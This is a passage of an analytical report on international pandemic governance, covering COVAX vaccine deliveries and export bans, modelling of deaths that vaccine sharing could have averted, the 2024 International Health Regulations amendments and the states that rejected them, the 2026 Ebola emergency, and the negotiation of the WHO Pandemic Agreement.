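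The United States gave its vaccine contracts priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that requires suppliers to fill rated orders before others. The ratings covered ingredients and equipment as well as finished doses. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked President Biden to allow raw materials to be exported.

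The European Union began requiring permission for vaccine exports on 30 January 2021, after AstraZeneca had cut its expected deliveries to the bloc. In March Italy, with the European Commission's agreement, blocked about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia, arguing that Australia was not a vulnerable country and that the EU was short of vaccine. The EU exempted shipments to COVAX and approved nearly all other requests, so the controls directly stopped few doses. But Australia had a valid contract for the blocked doses, which showed that countries relying on foreign factories could be denied vaccine they had ordered.

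India's export halt did far more damage to COVAX. The Serum Institute made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence, and Gavi had helped to arrange the technology transfer so that the institute's factories could supply both COVAX and India. In April 2021, after a severe second wave of infections hit the country, the government imposed what Gavi calls a de facto ban on vaccine exports. The institute's shipments to COVAX fell far short for the rest of the year, and hundreds of millions of doses meant for COVAX went to Indians instead.

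India was a lower-middle-income country in the middle of a disaster, and was itself one of the 92 countries COVAX was meant to supply, so it would be unfair to treat the ban as simple greed. Gavi estimates that India's vaccinations, more than 80 percent of which used the Serum Institute's product, averted 3.6 million deaths in 2021. The ban still shows that COVAX took a large risk by depending so heavily on one country, and that rich and poor governments alike will keep doses at home under enough pressure.

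### What COVAX delivered

By June 2021, COVAX had signed contracts for 2.155 billion doses in 2021, slightly more than its target (Gavi, 2021). But it had delivered only 957 million by the end of the year, less than half of what it had first promised, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*.

Gavi's white paper gives a more favorable figure of 830 million doses delivered to lower-income countries by the end of 2021, about 88 percent of the 950 million intended for them. It reports that COVAX reached the 950 million target in mid-January 2022. Both figures can be right, because Gavi had moved supply away from the self-financing countries, many of which no longer needed it. The 88 percent is the better measure of what poorer countries received over the year, but it doesn't show when they received it. Deliveries slowed sharply until August, in the months when people had the least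 immunity from earlier infection. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 1 October 2021 low-income countries had given only 3.6 doses per 100 people, while richer countries had on average given more than one dose per person.

How quickly COVAX began deliveries depends on which doses count as its first. The white paper dates COVAX's first doses to January 2021, 39 days after rich countries began vaccinating, but India received these doses from its own Serum Institute. The board report starts with the first shipments to Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, which arrived within 80 days. Even that was much faster than in the 2009 influenza pandemic, when rich countries' advance contracts left too little manufacturing capacity for the WHO and for countries without contracts during at least the first year.

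Hoarding was one obstacle. Many poor countries also lacked the staff, refrigeration and money to use doses quickly once supplies grew. At the start of 2022, 34 of the donor-funded countries had vaccinated less than 10 percent of their people. COVAX still supplied 82 percent of the doses that low-income countries received in 2021, and most of those countries would have had very few doses without it.

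By 2 October 2023, COVAX had delivered 1.97 billion doses to 146 countries, including 1.76 billion to donor-funded countries, according to a board presentation by Gavi (2023). The scheme closed at the end of that year. It had delivered roughly the number of doses it had promised for 2021, but about two years late. By then the shortage had turned into a surplus. Usher (2023) reported in *Gavi commits USD 1.65 billion for COVID vaccines* that $2.7 billion of COVAX's money was unspent and that demand was close to zero.

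### How many deaths could sharing have averted?

Researchers have tried to answer this question with epidemic models, and their results depend heavily on whether they assume that poorer countries' extra doses come from richer countries or add those doses without specifying a source.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccination averted 19.8 million deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. This figure is based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. The estimate based only on officially reported COVID-19 deaths is 14.4 million. Watson and colleagues built a model that divides each country's people by age and stage of infection, and fitted it to deaths in 185 countries and territories to estimate how easily the virus was spreading over time. They then simulated the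 epidemic without vaccines and compared the deaths.

One modelling study of the shortfall simulated faster vaccination in the countries that had missed a target, so that each just reached it. If the 41 countries below COVAX's 20 percent coverage target had met it, a further 156,900 people would have lived. If the 96 countries and regions below the WHO's 40 percent target had met that one, the figure would have been 599,300. These scenarios take no doses from other countries, so they measure the deaths caused by scarcity in poorer countries but do not address who should have given up vaccine.

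Meeting the 20 percent target in all 92 countries would have increased the number of deaths that vaccines averted worldwide by less than 1 percent, partly because the target was modest and more than half of the countries had reached it. In low-income countries, though, meeting it would have increased the number of deaths averted by 45 percent.

In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) modeled how redistributing a fixed world supply of vaccines among 152 countries would have affected deaths. They estimated that full sharing from the start of 2021, in proportion to the number of people still unvaccinated, would have reduced deaths by 1.3 million by the end of the year. Deaths would have fallen by 39 percent in low-income countries but risen by 22 percent in high-income ones, if people in rich countries had behaved as they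 actually did.

This is the clearest evidence that rich governments were not simply mistaken about their interests. Moore and colleagues did find that rich countries could have reduced the harm to themselves from sharing vaccines by lifting their restrictions more slowly. Global deaths since the start of the pandemic would then have been 84 per 100,000 people instead of 133. But this second result assumes that the virus becomes more contagious as total infections rise, so with enough sharing and caution the Delta variant never appears in the model. Fewer infections do give a virus fewer chances to mutate, but nobody can know whether Delta would still have emerged.

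Rich countries would have done much more good by sharing vaccines once they had vaccinated people over 65 than by waiting until they had offered everyone two doses, because by late 2021 many people in poor countries had already been infected. A rule that let each country protect its oldest people first and then required it to share might have been easier to accept than full pooling, but someone would still have had to enforce it.

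Gozzi and colleagues tried to separate the effects of dose numbers and timing in 20 poorer countries. Vaccinating at the US rate would have averted between 54 and 94 percent of deaths, depending on the country. Starting on the same day as the United States, with no additional doses, would have averted between 6 and 50 percent. The first, higher range depends on many extra doses and the clinics to give them.

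Agrawal and colleagues objected that such models extrapolate from clinical trials, while real people change their behaviour after vaccination and are exposed to new variants. They instead compared weekly excess deaths in 43 countries as vaccination progressed at different speeds, and applied the result to 141 countries. They estimated that vaccines averted about 2.4 million deaths by August 2021, and that distributing them in proportion to population would have averted 670,000 more. One weakness is that weekly death records exist for only a limited number of countries, and the poorest countries may differ from these. The estimate of 2.4 million is also far lower than that of Watson and colleagues, and the shorter period may not explain the whole gap.

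A further objection to all of these estimates is that equal sharing might have changed how much vaccine was produced. Moore and colleagues, for example, held supply constant, but governments had paid for much of it because they expected to be served first, and they might have paid for less if they had known they would have to share equally. Moore and colleagues suggest that sharing could also have increased supply, since rich countries that had to wait longer would have had more reason to expand production. More production would have helped in either case. Italia, Della Rossa and Dercole (2023), in *Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity and access*, found that sharing the existing doses equally would not have been enough to stop the pandemic.

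I would not put much weight on any single figure.

### The case for national purchasing

The best defence of the advance purchases is that they helped to create the vaccines everyone later wanted. A company that builds a factory for an unproven vaccine may lose its money if the trial fails or the outbreak ends. In an advance purchase agreement, the buyer takes on part of that risk by promising to pay for a fixed number of doses. *"No Regrets" Purchasing in a pandemic* (Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi, 2022) reports that by February 2021 the United States had agreements worth $11.92 billion with three manufacturers or partnerships for 700 million doses. The world market for influenza vaccines had been worth $5 billion to $6 billion a year.

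On this view, ordering five doses per person was prudent. Nobody knew which vaccines would work, so governments ordered several and had too many doses when most of the vaccines did. Thornton and colleagues, who include staff of UNICEF's purchasing division, think buying too much is generally better than buying too little. They also admit it is hard to tell how much time the agreements saved, because governments paid for research directly and regulators shortened their procedures at the same time.

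The defence is strong for the early spending but weaker for the priority access that came with it. A government can pay for a factory without insisting on the first hundred million doses, or can agree to release doses once its most vulnerable people are protected. A fair reply is that taxpayers would have been less willing to pay on those terms. COVAX was meant to finance factories for everyone, but it had raised only about a third of its first $2 billion for poorer countries when some rich governments had already signed for several doses per person. A central buyer that has to raise its money after an emergency begins will usually place its orders late.

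### The dispute over vaccine patents

Poorer countries also tried to increase supply by changing the rules on who could make vaccines. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments for the duration of the pandemic. More than 100 countries came to support the proposal. The United States backed a waiver only for vaccines in May 2021, but the European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted.

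Supporters of a waiver argued that companies which had received so much public money should not be able to stop others from making the vaccines. *Compulsory licensing of trade secrets* cites WHO figures showing that low-income countries had administered only 0.3 percent of the world's doses by 5 May 2021. Opponents replied that patents were not the main bottleneck, since a new manufacturer would also need ingredients, trained staff and the original maker's know-how. They also argued that a waiver would discourage investment in the next pandemic. The point about know-how was sound, but it equally supported a broader waiver that covered trade secrets.

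On 17 June 2022, WTO members reached a compromise that allowed developing countries, for five years, to authorise companies to make COVID-19 vaccines without the patent holder's consent and to export them more freely to one another. Trade law already let governments override patents in some circumstances, so the main change was to the limits on exports. The decision did not force companies to share trade secrets. Members put off a decision on tests and treatments and never agreed to include them. Vaccines were plentiful by then, and the compromise had little effect on supply.

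Poorer states had seen promises to share vaccines fail while doses were scarce, and the rules change only after the shortage had ended. This gave them more reason to want international rules on vaccines, but much less reason to accept voluntary ones. In later talks on a pandemic treaty, many refused to promise quick access to virus samples and genetic data unless binding contracts with manufacturers guaranteed them a share of the resulting vaccines.

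## The amended International Health Regulations

From 2022, governments negotiated a new pandemic treaty and a revision of the IHR in parallel. Amending the IHR was quicker because an amendment, unlike a treaty, binds every party that does not reject it before a deadline. The IHR have 196 parties (the WHO's 194 members in 2019 plus Liechtenstein and the Holy See), so this rule covers nearly every country.

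### The 2022 change to the deadlines

The United States made the first proposals, which the WHO (2022) sent to all parties on 20 January 2022. The Biden administration wanted the WHO to be able to act on reports of an outbreak without first consulting the affected government. It also wanted a warning level below a full emergency and a committee to review compliance. African governments objected to rushing these changes and wanted to negotiate them together with measures on fair access to vaccines.

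In May 2022 the Assembly adopted only the procedural part, which cut the time for rejecting a future amendment from 18 months to 10 and the time before an amendment takes effect from 24 months to 12. The Assembly left everything else to a working group of member states.

The old deadlines still applied to this first change. WHO sent the formal notice, *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022), on 31 May 2022 and gave governments until 1 December 2023 to respond. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the change, so they kept the longer deadlines. For everyone else, the shorter deadlines took effect on 31 May 2024, one day before the Assembly adopted a much larger set of amendments.

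The WHO notified governments of the 2024 amendments on 19 September 2024, after checking that the texts in six languages matched. This gave each government until 19 July 2025 to reject them or enter reservations, as British ministers told Parliament. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, and the WHO first used them in an Ebola emergency. Under the old deadlines, they would have taken effect a year later, four months after the WHO declared that emergency.

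### What governments proposed and what survived

The working group began with about 300 proposed amendments, according to BioSpectrum India (2024). WHO's *Proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) collects submissions from 15 governments, four of which wrote on behalf of regional blocs. Some proposals were technical. Brazil, for example, wanted governments to assess each outbreak with 17 yes-or-no questions and treat a score above 11 as a potential international emergency.

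The larger disagreement was about the purpose of the rules. The United States and the EU mostly wanted faster and fuller information about outbreaks. Many poorer countries, which had just waited a year or more for vaccines, wanted the rules to cover access to medical products and help with health systems. According to the People's Health Movement's *WGIHR Newsletter 1* (2023), Botswana, Kenya, Eswatini and Peru proposed adding equity, solidarity and stronger health systems to the article on the rules' scope, and global North countries generally opposed any change to that article. The adopted version adds only preparation for outbreaks. Equity and solidarity appear instead in the article on principles, where they create no specific obligations.

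Five of the proposals would have changed the balance between the WHO and its members the most.

| Proposal | Main backers | The adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Binding recommendations | Developing countries | Recommendations remain advisory |
| A duty to follow a response led by the WHO | Developing countries | States promise to assist each other and the WHO, within their laws and resources |
| Release of outbreak information without the state's consent | United States, EU | The WHO still approaches the government first, and can share information if it refuses to cooperate |
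| An intermediate alert | United States, EU | No intermediate alert; a new level above the existing one |
| Compliance review | United States, EU, African states | A committee with no power to punish |

*Binding recommendations and a WHO-led response.* One proposal would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of the WHO's recommendations. Another would have had states recognise the WHO as the leader of the international response and undertake to follow its advice. This second proposal was largely about vaccines, although critics later read both as a plan for lockdowns ordered by the WHO. It would also have had the WHO draw up an allocation plan for scarce medical products, and had countries with factories increase production on request. Those countries had little reason to accept it after 2021. Governments in general also had a reason to keep the WHO's advice optional, since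 many had ignored its advice on travel in 2020.

*Information.* The EU proposed that the WHO share with other states any information whose validity it had assessed, not only what governments had reported. But some states wanted to restrict the WHO. Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, proposed that the WHO assess outbreaks by criteria "agreed with Member States". The Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union shared this idea. A weaker version survived, in which the Assembly asked the Director-General to consult members when developing the method of assessing risk.

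The EU also proposed a new principle that governments and the WHO should take precautions with unknown pathogens. No other proposal came as close to correcting the WHO's January 2020 messages about spread between people, but the adopted article on principles doesn't include it. The EU's proposal that states hand over samples and genetic material within a fixed number of hours was also left out of the IHR, and governments continued that dispute in the treaty talks.

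The EU proposed letting the Director-General declare an "intermediate" or regional emergency through the same procedure as a full one. Governments instead added a level of alert above a full emergency, which would not have helped the divided emergency committee of January 2020.

The United States proposed a compliance committee in 2022, and the EU and African states later proposed their own. African states especially wanted to know whether richer countries were delivering the help they had promised. These different aims may explain why so many governments supported a committee in principle but agreed on only a mild one.

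Access to medical products was the hardest subject to settle. Knowledge Ecology International's *WHO International Health Regulations* (2024) published details of a 72-page draft from late April 2024, five weeks before the deadline. Governments had already agreed on the articles about notifying the WHO of outbreaks and sharing information about them, but the article on responding to outbreaks, which covered access to medical products, was still full of brackets marking disputed words. Governments settled that article only on 1 June, the last day of the Assembly, and adopted the whole package by consensus. According to a WHO draft, the resolution was formally proposed by six countries: France, Indonesia, Kenya, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia and the United States.

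The need for consensus probably weakened the amendments. The Assembly can legally adopt amendments by majority, but a state that loses the vote can reject them, so a majority gains little by outvoting the states whose cooperation it needs most.

### What the amendments added

*The pandemic emergency.* The adopted text, WHO's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), defines this as a public health emergency of international concern that a communicable disease has caused and that meets four further conditions:

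- The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society.

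All four conditions must hold. Because the definition includes the words "high risk", the Director-General can, at least in principle, declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full. The definition also fixes a problem from March 2020, when many governments waited for Tedros to use the word "pandemic" although it had no legal meaning. But declaring a pandemic emergency gives him no new power over states, because the recommendations that follow are still advice.

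*National IHR authorities.* Governments already had an office that exchanged urgent messages with the WHO. They must now also name an authority to coordinate how the regulations are carried out at home, and adjust their laws or administration where appropriate. This modest duty could still be useful, because a WHO message to a health ministry does little good if nobody can get the airports, laboratories and provincial governments to act on it.

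All parties to the IHR belong to the new implementation committee, which discusses how the rules are working and helps states to carry them out. Its role is defined as "facilitative and consultative", and it cannot punish states. This falls far short of the regular reviews of each country's preparedness that the expert committee on the IHR recommended in 2021, though governments could use the meetings to ask each other difficult questions. The Assembly required the first meeting to take place by September 2026 and will review the amended rules as a whole in 2027.

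The amendments create a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to identify what developing countries need and find donors to pay for it. Countries are not required to contribute to it. The Assembly also allowed later agreements to use the mechanism, so that the pandemic treaty would not need a separate one.

*Medical products.* In an international emergency, the WHO must now work to remove barriers to timely and fair access to vaccines, medicines, tests and protective equipment. States undertake to support this by encouraging manufacturers to cooperate and, where appropriate, by publishing the relevant terms of their research contracts. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2024), in *IHR 2005 amendments adopted, includes equity-related provisions*, presented these provisions as an attempt to address unequal access during COVID-19. The attempt is limited, since nothing in them would have stopped rich countries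 from buying several vaccine doses per person in 2020, or India from halting vaccine exports in 2021.

Lawyers at the NUS Centre for International Law (2024) thought the changes could gradually raise countries' basic capacities if governments provided the money and staff. That is a fair reading. The amendments gave the WHO a new alert level and some new tasks, and gave states several new duties, but did little to fix the old problem of enforcement.

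### The states that rejected them

Eleven of the 196 parties, less than 6 percent, rejected the 2024 amendments, according to New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper. The earlier version of the rules still applies to those states, and they may withdraw their rejections at any time. The small number of rejections shows how well it works to bind states by default. But one of the eleven was the United States, which had helped write the text and given the WHO more money than any other country.

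The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sent the rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline and six months after the Trump administration took office. The United States would have had until March 2026 to decide if it had not persuaded the Assembly to shorten the deadlines in 2022.

Kennedy and Rubio (2025), in *United States Rejection of 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, argued that the amendments expanded the WHO's role in emergencies, gave it undue influence over American health policy, and risked interfering with the country's sovereign right to make that policy. They called the terms "vague and broad", which Xinhua's *US rejects amended WHO health regulations* (2025) also quoted, and said they would not tolerate international policies that infringed on Americans' speech, privacy or personal liberties.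 They also objected that the amendments did too little about the WHO's susceptibility to political pressure, above all from China. In a video quoted in The Hill's *US rejects amendments to WHO international health regulations*, Kennedy added that the changes invited the kind of propaganda and censorship he believed had occurred during the pandemic.

The release that Kennedy's department issued with the statement, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (HHS, 2025), went further, claiming that the amendments would let the WHO order global lockdowns, travel restrictions or any other measures it saw fit. It also warned that the amendments would bind the United States, despite its withdrawal from the WHO, unless the country rejected them in time.

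The claim about lockdowns is false. The amended IHR define both kinds of recommendation that the WHO can issue as "non-binding advice", and they keep the existing article on states' sovereign right to make their own health laws. Some proposals would have changed this, but governments had dropped them more than a year before Kennedy and Rubio wrote. The fear that the WHO would impose travel bans was also odd, since it has spent much of its time in recent emergencies asking governments to lift them.

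The other complaints have slightly more merit. The amendments did expand the WHO's role, mainly through the new alarm and its work on access to medical products. They also include addressing misinformation among the capacities that states should develop, which someone worried about censorship could reasonably dislike. But each government decides how to do this, and it must respect human rights and fundamental freedoms. Like all binding rules, these limit a state's freedom a little, but they carry no penalties.

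The amendments gave the WHO no right to enter a country or to see data that a government wants to withhold, so they would do little to address the complaint about China or prevent a repeat of January 2020. The usual remedy would be to give the WHO more authority, which Kennedy and Rubio opposed.

The warning about the deadline was correct, and it is the best argument on the American side. A government that did not send a rejection letter in time could be bound by new international duties without a vote in its legislature. Someone who cares about democratic consent can object to that procedure even when the duties are mild. But the United States easily avoided the amendments by sending one letter, and it faced no penalty for doing so.

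According to Health Policy Watch, Tedros replied that the American objections were based on inaccuracies. He pointed out that the United States had taken an active part in negotiating the amendments, and accepted that members had the right to reject them.

Italy's health minister, Orazio Schillaci, also sent a rejection dated 18 July, according to 9Colonne, an Italian news agency. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, attributed the rejections outside the United States mainly to worries about national sovereignty, and called rejection misguided because the amendments did not restrict sovereignty. Not all the rejections fit this explanation. Austria, for example, rejected the amendments as a temporary measure because its parliament had not yet approved them. Ten months is a short time for a country whose constitution requires a parliamentary vote, and such a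 country can reject the amendments first and withdraw the rejection later, so counting rejections overstates the opposition to the text itself.

### The Ebola emergency of 2026

The amended rules had their first serious test eight months after they took effect. On 5 May 2026 the WHO received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness in Ituri province, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. A laboratory in Kinshasa identified the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer cause of Ebola disease, on 15 May, according to the WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). The virus had no approved vaccine or treatment.

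Tedros declared a public health emergency of international concern on 17 May, but decided that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. The declaration came two days after the laboratory result and 12 days after the first alert. In 2020 he had taken 30 days from the first reports of COVID-19. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the figures he had at the time: eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in Ituri, and two confirmed cases in Kampala, the capital of Uganda. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected.

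Tedros also declared the emergency before convening an emergency committee of outside experts. He told reporters that no Director-General had done this before (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him on both points.

The 2005 rules already allowed this speed. When the Director-General and the affected government agree that an emergency exists, he needs the committee's views only on what to recommend. Congo and Uganda were open about their cases and did not resist the declaration, and Tedros could draw on his experience of January 2020. The amendments contributed little, since the main new decision they required of him was whether to use the higher alarm, and he decided against it.

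The quick declaration also came late in the outbreak, as the virus had already circulated for some time in an area with armed conflict and a large mobile population of miners. By mid-August Congo had reported 5,021 confirmed cases and 2,378 deaths, and Tedros admitted that the epidemic was "far from being under control", according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026). WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) records that he kept the emergency in force that month but again declined to call it a pandemic emergency. By 17 November the totals had passed 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in eight provinces, according to the WHO (2026).

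### Whether states followed the advice

On 17 May, in its first advice, the WHO said no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade. It argued that such measures push people towards informal crossings where nobody checks them, and hamper the response. The formal recommendations followed five days later in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). The WHO advised Congo and Uganda to screen departing travellers and stop patients and their contacts from travelling abroad. It advised other countries against suspending flights or refusing entry, and called on every state to report any travel measure it took.

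Uganda followed some of this advice early by postponing its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people. The EU's health committee decided that even entry screening was unnecessary, and in June the European Commission resisted American pressure to impose restrictions before the football World Cup.

Several other governments almost immediately did the opposite of what the WHO advised. From 18 May, the day after the declaration, the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan, according to CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States* (2026). Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) lists entry bans by Jordan and Bahrain on 19 May and by Canada from 27 May, while Thailand imposed a 21-day quarantine. On 13 July the United States began to keep even its own citizens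 in Congo off commercial flights home until they had spent 21 days in a third country. The Dutch airline KLM cancelled its flights to Uganda's main airport because other countries would no longer admit its crews.

The US health department told ABC News that its measures were targeted and based on evidence. There was a case for caution, since the disease was killing nearly half of its confirmed patients and had no approved vaccine. But Ebola does not spread through the air, and some bans covered South Sudan, which the declaration had not named as affected. When Tedros visited Kampala in June, he argued that Uganda was reporting its cases openly and that the restrictions mostly hurt its economy, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026). Uganda ended its outbreak in August with 20 confirmed cases, but it had lost flights despite its openness. The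 IHR were meant to limit this kind of penalty for reporting.

The IHR allow a government to go beyond the WHO's advice only if it has scientific grounds and restricts travel no more than necessary. It must also explain its measures to the WHO within 48 hours. Reza Khabook, a legal researcher at the University of Cologne, argued in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) that blanket bans based on nationality probably fail this test. These rules date from 2005, so rejecting the 2024 amendments did not free the United States from them. But the WHO can only ask a government to reconsider. In 2022 Mercosur proposed that the WHO publicise complaints about unjustified measures and that the Assembly review them, which might at least have embarrassed governments that imposed bans. That proposal was also dropped during the negotiations.

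Uganda, which had suffered from other countries' bans, also closed its own border with Congo, and Tedros asked it to reconsider, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Uganda should reconsider Congo border closure over Ebola, WHO's Tedros says*. In October it barred people who had been in Congo from passing through the country, after two travellers who had taken that route tested positive on reaching Kenya and Nigeria, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026). These cases are the best evidence that the fear behind the bans had some basis. It is hard to say how many more there would have been without restrictions, because airport screening and Ituri's remoteness also kept the number down.

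## How the Pandemic Agreement was negotiated and what it requires

The IHR cover few subjects, mainly detecting outbreaks and limiting their spread across borders. Governments that wanted rules on research contracts, vaccine factories and the sharing of doses turned to a treaty, which can cover much more but binds only the states that ratify it.

### From the first proposal to the missed deadline

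Charles Michel proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020, when rich countries had already reserved billions of vaccine doses. His joint article with Tedros and 24 national leaders followed in March 2021. The Assembly then held a special session and decided on its last day, 1 December 2021, to set up an Intergovernmental Negotiating Body (WONCA, *What Is the Zero Draft of the WHO CA+?*, 2023). Precious Matsoso of South Africa, who co-chaired the talks, later recalled that delegates at that session were still wearing masks.

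The mandate came 23 months after the first reports from Wuhan, and adoption took a little over 41 months more. This timing fits poorly with the idea that states hand over power while a disaster is fresh. Governments spent the worst months on the emergency and did not have a full draft to debate until February 2023, three months before Tedros declared the emergency over.

WHO's early *Working draft, presented on the basis of progress achieved* left open whether the result would be a treaty or a set of regulations. Governments chose a treaty, so no state would be bound by default. The draft's preamble already opened by reaffirming state sovereignty, before most of the public campaign against the agreement.

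The next version, the zero draft, came out on 1 February 2023. In the draft's introduction, the WHO (2023) criticized the "catastrophic failure of the international community" to show solidarity during COVID-19. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) counted 38 articles and 18 guiding principles in the draft. It also reported that the talks followed the rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

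A negotiating text followed in October 2023, and governments hoped to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2024. The WHO (2024) circulated an April draft resolution that would have opened the treaty for signature on 28 May. But governments still disagreed about sharing pathogens, vaccines and technology. In 2024 the Assembly adopted the IHR amendments and gave the treaty negotiators up to another year to finish.

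### The last sessions and the vote

The United States took part in the talks under President Biden, but Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, as the socialist news site WSWS (2025) reported. The session that February was the first without an American delegation. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) reports that some observers thought the American absence and cuts in health funding made the other delegations more willing to compromise. In April the negotiators worked for over 24 hours without a break and stopped on the morning of 12 April with one article unsettled. They agreed on the whole text early on 16 April.

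Most governments expected to adopt the agreement by consensus in May. But Slovakia, whose prime minister, Robert Fico, had criticised COVID-19 vaccines, demanded a vote in committee on 19 May. The agreement needed 83 votes, according to TASR's *World Health Assembly Approves Pandemic Agreement, Slovakia Abstains*. It received 124, with none against and 11 abstentions. The other 59 members were absent or had lost their vote because of unpaid dues. On 20 May the full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus.

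IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* lists the abstainers as Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. TWN (2025), a news service on developing countries, lists Guatemala instead of Egypt but relies on unnamed sources. Egypt is more likely to be correct because WSWS also lists it.

Countries abstained for different reasons. Fico said the agreement violated state sovereignty and interfered with human rights. Iran thought it too weak, citing a "lack of binding commitments" on access to medical products and technology. Iran and Paraguay also wanted to see the unfinished annex first. Others had not completed their domestic procedures, according to TWN. Jamaica abstained although it had just praised the agreement on behalf of 22 countries in the Americas.

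Governments that voted for the agreement committed themselves to very little, because they could still decline to ratify it. The 124 votes are good evidence that most governments wanted a treaty, but weaker evidence that they will accept its duties.

### How consensus weakened the text

The agreement received many more votes than the required two-thirds majority, which would have been only 90 even if all 11 abstainers had voted against it. But the negotiators had written the text by consensus, so any delegation could hold up the whole treaty over a single article.

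Qualifying a duty is the easiest way to satisfy a delegation that objects to it, and the final text is full of phrases such as "as appropriate" and "subject to the availability of resources", which let a government decide how much to do. The negotiators also postponed contested decisions. They left the details of pathogen-sharing to an annex, and the structure of a new supply network to a conference that will meet only after the treaty takes effect.

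If the text had been decided by majority vote, developing countries could have outvoted the states with large drug companies and adopted strong duties to share vaccines. But the outvoted states would then have stayed out, and the duties would have applied mostly to countries with few vaccines to share. This is the choice between breadth and depth that Cihon and colleagues described. The negotiators mostly chose breadth, but the United States still pulled out.

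Consensus also gave poorer countries a veto. Richer countries wanted better surveillance and quick access to pathogen samples, which poorer countries could refuse unless they received something in return. A consensus rule therefore weakens provisions most where the unwilling states would lose little if the talks failed, and less where both sides need something from each other. The history of three provisions illustrates this.

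*Technology transfer.* The zero draft supported waivers of intellectual property rights, which pleased campaigners for access to medicines, according to *Pandemic treaty zero draft wins NGO approval, compliance will be key* (Ravelo, 2023). The final text only requires states to cooperate, "as appropriate", on time-limited measures that they have already agreed to in other organisations. Any waiver would therefore still have to come from a body such as the WTO, where the COVID-19 waiver took 20 months to negotiate and achieved little.

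The final text also has states promote or otherwise encourage the transfer of technology "as mutually agreed". That phrase was the last point of dispute in April 2025. Some countries wanted transfers to be strictly voluntary, while others wanted ways to compel companies to share manufacturing know-how in a crisis. Germany tried to add the word "voluntary", as the drug industry had asked. Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025* argues that the addition might have stopped governments from using existing laws to force a transfer.

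The negotiators settled the dispute with a footnote to all seven mentions of technology transfer "as mutually agreed". It defines the phrase as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", without prejudice to rights and obligations under other international agreements. The treaty therefore does not force companies to share what they know, but governments that can already override patents under trade law may still override them. "Willingly undertaken" is very close to "voluntary", so the supporters of stronger duties mainly kept powers they already had.

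*Compliance review.* Under the zero draft, the treaty's governing body would have approved procedures for promoting compliance and dealing with violations. Ravelo reported that some experts already found this too weak. Preparedness monitoring and compliance were still separate themes in the drafts compared in *Thematic Text Comparison* (Hosseinalipour and Morich, 2023) that June. In the final text, each state monitors its own preparedness and can ask the WHO for technical help. The states that join will later set up a review mechanism, which must be "non-adversarial, non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. Almost every government has something to fear from an inspection of its record, so few had a reason to fight for a stronger mechanism.

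*A fixed share of products.* The zero draft proposed that the WHO receive 20 percent of the production of vaccines and other pandemic products, half as a donation and half at affordable prices. The 20 percent figure remained after more than two years of talks. Under the final text, each participating manufacturer must sign a binding contract to give the WHO rapid access, in a pandemic emergency, to a target of 20 percent of its vaccines, medicines and tests as it makes them. The manufacturer donates at least 10 percent of its production and reserves the rest of the 20 percent for the WHO at affordable prices.

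The negotiators weakened this provision too. The text targets 20 percent rather than guaranteeing it, and gives companies some flexibility over the part they sell. More importantly, it leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex, so it is unclear which companies would have to take part. South Africa, speaking for the African states, called the target a "positive first step" (Cullinan, 2025, *Country After Country Endorse Pandemic Agreement in Enormous Show of Support*). Still, the target is much more specific than anything in the treaty on technology or compliance, probably because richer countries could not get a system for sharing pathogens without it.

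### What states would have to do

The final text has 35 articles. In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a legal duty, while "should", "is urged" and "are encouraged" do not. "Shall endeavour" creates only a duty to try, and "shall consider" creates only a duty to think about doing something. The table gives the main duties in the text that the WHO (2025) published with the resolution.

| Subject | What a state "shall" do | What weakens the duty |
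|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Carry out national plans for preventing and detecting outbreaks | Depends on national law and available resources |
| Research | Adopt a policy on access terms in publicly funded research contracts | The terms themselves are optional |
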